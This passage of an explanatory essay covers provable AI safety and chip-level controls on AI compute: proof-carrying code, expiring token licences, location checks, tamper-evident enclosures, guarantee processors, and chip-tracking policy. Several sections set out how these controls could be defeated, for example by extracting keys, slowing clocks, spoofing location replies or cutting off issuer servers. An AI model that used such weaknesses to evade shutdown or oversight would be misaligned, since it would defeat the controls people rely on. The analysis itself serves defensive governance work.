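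Addition is an easy case because a short exact algorithm exists. Nobody knows of a comparable program for recognising a face or holding a conversation. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that networks owe their advantage to how they learn, so conventional software could run the algorithms they learn without losing performance. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that explicit software will match machine learning at what machine learning does best. In a later talk, also called *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) conjectured that more intelligent networks will be able to export a larger fraction of what they know. If that is right, the method will work best on the most dangerous systems, but the evidence so far comes from much simpler tasks.

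Omohundro offers a way to avoid translating the whole network. The network can remain a black box as long as it doesn't act directly. For each dangerous task, it must produce a simple program or plan, along with a proof that the program or plan meets the safety requirements. A trusted checker then decides whether to allow it. This approach is sensible where the requirements are clear, as in the control of a power station.

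However, a GPU that accepts only proof-carrying code would seem unable to train or run the unverified network that discovers the algorithms. One solution would be a weaker specification for such networks. The program that runs the network could carry a proof that the network's output goes only to the checker, with no claim about what the network computes. Tegmark and Omohundro allow different specifications at different levels of risk, which would permit this, but the chip would then enforce containment rather than good behaviour.

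### How the bet on AI-written proofs stands

In 2023 the plan depended on a forecast that AI would soon take over proving programs correct. Tegmark and Omohundro cited a system that proved 82.6 per cent of a collection of Metamath theorems, but they acknowledged that fully automatic software verification was not yet good enough. Goldhaber and Omohundro reported in *Provably Safe AI: Worldview and Projects* (2024) that many researchers expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD in about two years.

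By November 2025, according to Tegmark, AI's success rate at proving that existing code meets its specification had risen from 68 to 96 per cent in one year. His group also tested a harder task he calls vericoding, in which a person writes the formal specification and AI writes the program and the proof. AI succeeded on 82 per cent of tasks in Dafny, 44 per cent in Rust, a widely used programming language, and 27 per cent in Lean, a language for writing and checking proofs. These figures are a year old, and AI provers have improved a great deal since. However, the benchmark tasks are much smaller than an operating system for a data centre. Tegmark's collaborators have begun verifying the messaging app Signal, which is a better test of whether the method scales.

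Other computer scientists expect formal verification to be widely adopted. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that AI would bring it into mainstream software engineering after decades on the fringe. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) describes Amazon's cloud division using Lean to verify Cedar, its language for access-control rules. According to the essay, the one job left to humans is deciding whether the question is the right one.

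Work on provably compliant hardware includes deciding whether the formal description matches the device. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* (2025) notes that a proof connects a program to its specification, but not the specification to the world. Dickson had predicted that AI would help with proving long before it helped with modelling and specification. Ammann expects AI assistants to speed up modelling too, by suggesting parts of a model and finding cases that its human designers missed. AI's gains in proving don't settle their disagreement about modelling.

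A bet about a lock comes closer to testing it. The projects that Goldhaber and Omohundro proposed in 2024 included a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody could pick it. Hatfield-Dodds bet $10,000 against $1,000 from a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that no such lock would be made in time. The co-author can win only if somebody produces a verified design and at least three physical copies by the end of 2026, and the lock then withstands expert attempts to pick it during 2027. The co-author later put the chance of success below 10 per cent, because no relevant project had started.

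The lack of a project may reflect a lack of interest more than impossibility. But people discussing the bet had already asked what counts as picking, and whether it would include using a key-shaped device with adjustable cuts and pressure sensors. Omohundro suggested separating the part of the lock that senses the key from the part that decides whether the key is correct, so that an attacker could learn nothing by probing. A prover could check that idea only after someone had formally described the metal parts and the attacker's tools.

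## Chip mechanisms proposed to enforce rules on AI

A chip can enforce some useful rules without any proof about the program it runs. Tegmark and Omohundro list four such uses for provably compliant hardware: programs that expire, chips that work only in permitted places, chips that need a steady supply of signed tokens, and chips that can be shut down by withholding the tokens. These are examples of hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are features built into or around an AI chip that limit, report or license its use. Rules like "stop at midnight" can be written without defining harm, which is the hardest part of the larger plan.

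### Expiry dates, borders and tokens

An expiring program carries a date after which the chip will not run it. The chip needs its own clock, and the proof or signature must cover the date, or the user could edit it. The rule works only on chips that enforce it, so if someone can get a working copy onto an ordinary GPU, it will run indefinitely.

Tegmark and Omohundro suggest building a GPS module into the chip to restrict where it works. But GPS signals are faint, and a nearby transmitter can imitate them. Later proposals instead measure how quickly the chip answers a message. Suppose a trusted computer in Singapore sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it within 10 milliseconds. Light covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so the signal travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back. The chip is therefore within 1,500 kilometres of Singapore,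 which rules out mainland China. The owner can delay the answer, but that only makes the chip seem further away. However, anyone who copied the key out of the chip could answer from a laptop in Singapore while the chip was somewhere else.

Tegmark and Omohundro describe a mechanism that they call a "crypto drip" and credit to the physicist Anthony Aguirre. The chip works only while it holds a valid token, a short message with the issuer's digital signature. A regulator could issue tokens to a project it had approved as safe, and the project would pass them on to its machines.

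An issuer can shut down chips that need tokens to run by no longer renewing the tokens, without having to find the chips or send them anything. For example, suppose a cluster has 10,000 chips, each token works on one chip for 24 hours, and renewals are spread evenly through the day. If the issuer stops renewing tokens at noon on Monday, about 417 chips stop every hour, half the cluster is off by midnight, and the last chip stops by noon on Tuesday.

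When the issuer stops supplying tokens, the average chip can still run for 12 hours, so the cluster does another 120,000 chip-hours of work. One-hour tokens would cut this to 5,000 chip-hours, but the issuer would have to produce 240,000 tokens a day instead of 10,000, and a fault that kept it offline for an hour would stop the whole cluster. The issuer must also not issue tokens far in advance, because an owner with a month's supply could keep running the chips for a month.

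*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) argues that an expiring licence is the only reliable kind of remote off switch. The owner controls which messages reach the chip and could block a direct command to stop, whereas blocking the tokens that renew the licence would only shut down the owner's own chips.

### What the off switch depends on

The token scheme works only if four conditions hold. A proof about the chip's design can establish part of each one:

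| Condition | What a design proof can show | What rests on manufacture or physical protection |
|---|---|---|
| The chip accepts only genuine, current tokens | The checking circuit follows the signature scheme exactly | The factory built that circuit, and nobody has replaced the issuer's public key stored in it |
| There is no path around the check | No work can start in any mode, including test modes, until the check succeeds | Nobody has rewired the chip or disturbed it so that the check gives a wrong answer |
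| Nobody can reset the clock | No command can set the clock back | The clock survives a loss of power, and nobody has slowed it down |
| Nobody can extract the chip's secret key | The chip's outputs do not reveal the key | Nobody can read the key with a probe or infer it from the chip's power use |

A clock that runs at half speed makes a 24-hour token last 48 hours, even if the logic that reads the clock is correct.

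The design proofs look feasible, since engineers already use equivalence proofs to check circuits against their specifications. But common signature schemes require multiplying very large numbers, and Drzevitzky's solver could not handle multipliers. Engineers would probably need to split the proof into parts or use a proof assistant.

The scheme also depends on the issuer, outside the chip, keeping its private signing key secret. Anyone who stole the key could make tokens for every chip in the cluster.

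### Tamper detection

Engineers can protect the chip physically by sealing it in an enclosure that detects intrusion. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe enclosure walls that contain a fine conducting track. A circuit continuously measures the track's electrical properties, which change if somebody drills or cuts into it. Other sensors can detect radiation, lasers, unusual voltages and sudden temperature changes, and a battery keeps them working when someone unplugs the machine.

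When the sensors detect an intrusion, the device erases its secret keys, a step known as zeroisation. The attacker can then no longer use the chip's identity or read data that only those keys could decrypt. But the rest of the chip may still work, and an attacker could try to use its computing power without the licence check. Petrie and Aarne therefore also consider permanently damaging the chip, for instance by discharging a large capacitor into it or activating thousands of tiny one-way switches inside it.

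Another option is to derive the key from electrical quirks of the enclosure wall, so that breaking the wall destroys the key. This needs no battery, but it can take seconds to work, which is too slow to stop some attacks. A simpler enclosure would only show that somebody had opened it, which may be enough if inspectors visit regularly and violations have consequences.

Self-destruction creates a new risk because a saboteur who can't get into the enclosure may still be able to disable the device by triggering its tamper response. This is a denial-of-service attack, which stops the rightful owner from using the device. A false alarm would do the same damage. Petrie and colleagues propose keeping the tamper response separate from the device's other electronics, so that nobody could trigger it remotely and a saboteur would have to reach each machine in person.

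Erasing the keys in a rented GPU would mostly cause a financial loss, but doing so in a power station's controller might cause the outage the attacker wanted. Tegmark and Omohundro recognise this risk and want networks of devices that keep working when an attacker destroys some of them.

They would also like a proof that the sensors detect every physically possible attack, but that would need a model covering even attacks nobody has thought of. When Petrie and Aarne wrote, four existing devices had the highest rating under FIPS 140, an American standard for cryptographic hardware, and nobody had publicly broken any of them. Petrie and Aarne still think a state could probably defeat the best enclosures available. Those devices also protect small security processors, whereas a single AI chip can give off 1,200 watts of heat, which its enclosure has to release while still keeping tools out.

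### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

Petrie, Aarne, Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple propose adding a second, smaller processor, the guarantee processor, inside the enclosure. It would monitor the data and instructions entering and leaving the AI chip, and could sign statements about the chip's work. It could optionally block work that broke a set of rules. Signed software updates could change the rules, and the chip might have to install an update every three months or stop working. The British research agency ARIA commissioned the proposal.

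For example, guarantee processors could enforce a limit on the size of training runs. Each processor would count the arithmetic operations behind an intermediate result and attach a signed receipt, and the next processor would add its own count. At the end, the system could certify that training took fewer operations than the limit without revealing the model or the exact total. Two rival governments could then check each other's training runs without sharing their designs.

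Showing that no larger run took place is harder. The operator would have to account for all of its chips' time. A thousand chips provide 720,000 chip-hours in 30 days, so receipts for 600,000 would leave 120,000 to explain. A developer could also divide a large system into several networks that each stayed below the limit. Petrie and colleagues expect this to make the system less capable and suggest lower limits to compensate.

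Some rules depend on facts that the processor cannot measure. For example, using AI to search a program for security flaws may involve the same computation whether the user wants to repair the flaws or exploit them. Petrie and colleagues accept that their devices can enforce a distinction only if it shows up in the computation.

Dalrymple's original, more ambitious idea was for bug-free, tamper-proof chips to enforce an internationally agreed set of rules without reporting anything to an authority. The rules would also restrict future updates, so that none could turn the chips into surveillance tools. The 2025 proposal describes key parts of this as infeasible, at least in early versions. To restrict updates this way, engineers would have to define terms like "backdoor" in a formal language. They would also need a bottom layer of firmware, the chip's built-in software, that nobody could ever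 change.

Petrie and Aarne's 25 requirements for a complete system do not include a formal proof of any component. That permanent layer would be an obvious candidate for one, because mistakes in it could not be corrected. To establish trust in the guarantee processor, Petrie and Aarne suggest publishing its design, letting outsiders audit it and scanning randomly selected chips. They note that some security logic on Nvidia's existing chips already appears to be formally verified.

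Another suggestion, which would suit the Paderborn method well, is to run some or all of the guarantee logic on an FPGA. The public could inspect its configuration, and its regular structure might make physical changes easier to spot.

The complete system was still a proposal in 2025. Researchers had built a prototype that monitors an AI chip's power use, which can help identify the type of work the chip is doing and is hard to fake without altering the hardware. Nvidia had also released an early version of confidential computing, which encrypts data in use and produces signed evidence of the software a machine has loaded. It worked within a single server, and Nvidia did not claim that it could resist sophisticated physical attacks. Software built on it could help an honest developer prove what had run on a machine, but could not stop the owner from running something else.

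Location checks and operating licences require much less from a chip. A location check needs a protected key and a trusted computer nearby, while a licence needs a signature check, a clock and a way to stop the chip. Petrie and Aarne think manufacturers may be able to add licensing to existing chips through firmware. But a licensed chip in the right country can run any program, including a dangerous one. A regulator could make the licence depend on a safety audit, but the protection would then come from the audit rather than from a proof about the program.

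### Tracking chips in practice

Governments are currently most interested in where chips are located, because the United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China. On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee he believed people were smuggling computers containing the company's chips, according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026).

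Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make chip smuggling easier to detect. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Within a year of becoming law, that version would require covered chips that go abroad to have, as far as practicable, a security mechanism that can reliably reveal illegal diversion. The Commerce Department could choose a mechanism that uses hardware, firmware or software, or it could choose periodic inspections, so the law might not require any change to the chips. Rehman objects that the inspections would not have to be a surprise, so a smuggler could have time to prepare.

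The Chip Security Act had not become law by early December, but negotiators were considering it for the annual defence bill. According to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), quoting Politico, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee had just backed a group of bills restricting chip sales to China. His support probably helps the Act, though the article does not name it.

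The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia representatives had told him the company could track chips, according to an interview summarised in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

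On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI computing to use Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips. The software already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. This is strong evidence that location checks are feasible for cooperative customers. But it doesn't show that the checks would work against an owner who tampers with the software or the chip, as a smuggler would have reason to do. Nvidia also continues to inspect chips at customers' sites.

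### Objections from owners, governments and Nvidia

Many security researchers distrust any mechanism that must work against a chip's owner, because the owner has unlimited time alone with the chip. Petrie and Aarne reply that a mechanism can be useful without being unbreakable. Someone who wants to build a secret cluster has to defeat thousands of enclosures, and inspectors need to notice only a few of the broken ones. This reply is convincing if each attack is slow and expensive, but they admit that the cost per chip is hard to estimate. It also fails if breaking one chip reveals a secret that unlocks the rest, so every chip should have its own keys.

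The attack on FPGA bitstream encryption that Wiersema describes exploited a flaw in the silicon, so the manufacturer could not fix existing chips with an update. Engineers can reduce this risk by putting more of the mechanism in firmware, but that gives whoever signs the updates more power over the chips. A better approach is to keep the permanent part small and prove as much as possible about its design before manufacture.

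These mechanisms help little with chips already sold. Petrie and Aarne estimate that new hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips in frontier AI development after the manufacturer begins serious work. That includes one to four years to add the feature to all the leading designs. The rest is the time older chips take to stop being useful at the frontier, which could be longer if growth in computing power slows. Firmware updates and add-on devices would be faster, but smugglers can refuse to install them. Governments would have to rely on inspections and ordinary intelligence work to find the older chips.

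The off switch would also give its controller great power over companies and countries that depend on AI. Petrie and colleagues suggest sharing control among several governments. Suppose five governments can sign licences. If a licence needs one signature, the chips stop only when all five governments refuse. If it needs three, three refusals stop the chips, and if it needs all five, one refusal is enough. Requiring more signatures makes dangerous work harder to approve, but it also makes it easier for a few governments to shut down everyone else's chips.

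One way to limit this power is to let unlicensed chips keep doing some basic work, such as running approved models or computing in small clusters. Petrie and colleagues compare this to a bill of rights. It would protect ordinary users from a hostile issuer, but it would have to be hard to change, so governments could not reliably fix a loophole in it later. Alternatively, the chips could report violations without blocking anything, and governments would then have to enforce the rules by other means.

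Nvidia has publicly opposed kill switches. In a company blog post in August 2025, its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that they would be permanent weaknesses that hackers and hostile governments could exploit. He distinguished them from optional software that customers control. Fleet Intelligence began as that kind of software, but Nvidia now requires some customers to use it.

Reber's objection is strongest against a secret switch, and Petrie and colleagues would make their design public. Even with a public design, an attacker who disabled the issuer's servers could stop every chip that depended on them as soon as its token ran out. Longer-lasting tokens would give the issuer more time to recover, but they would also let a dangerous AI system run longer after the issuer had decided to shut it down.
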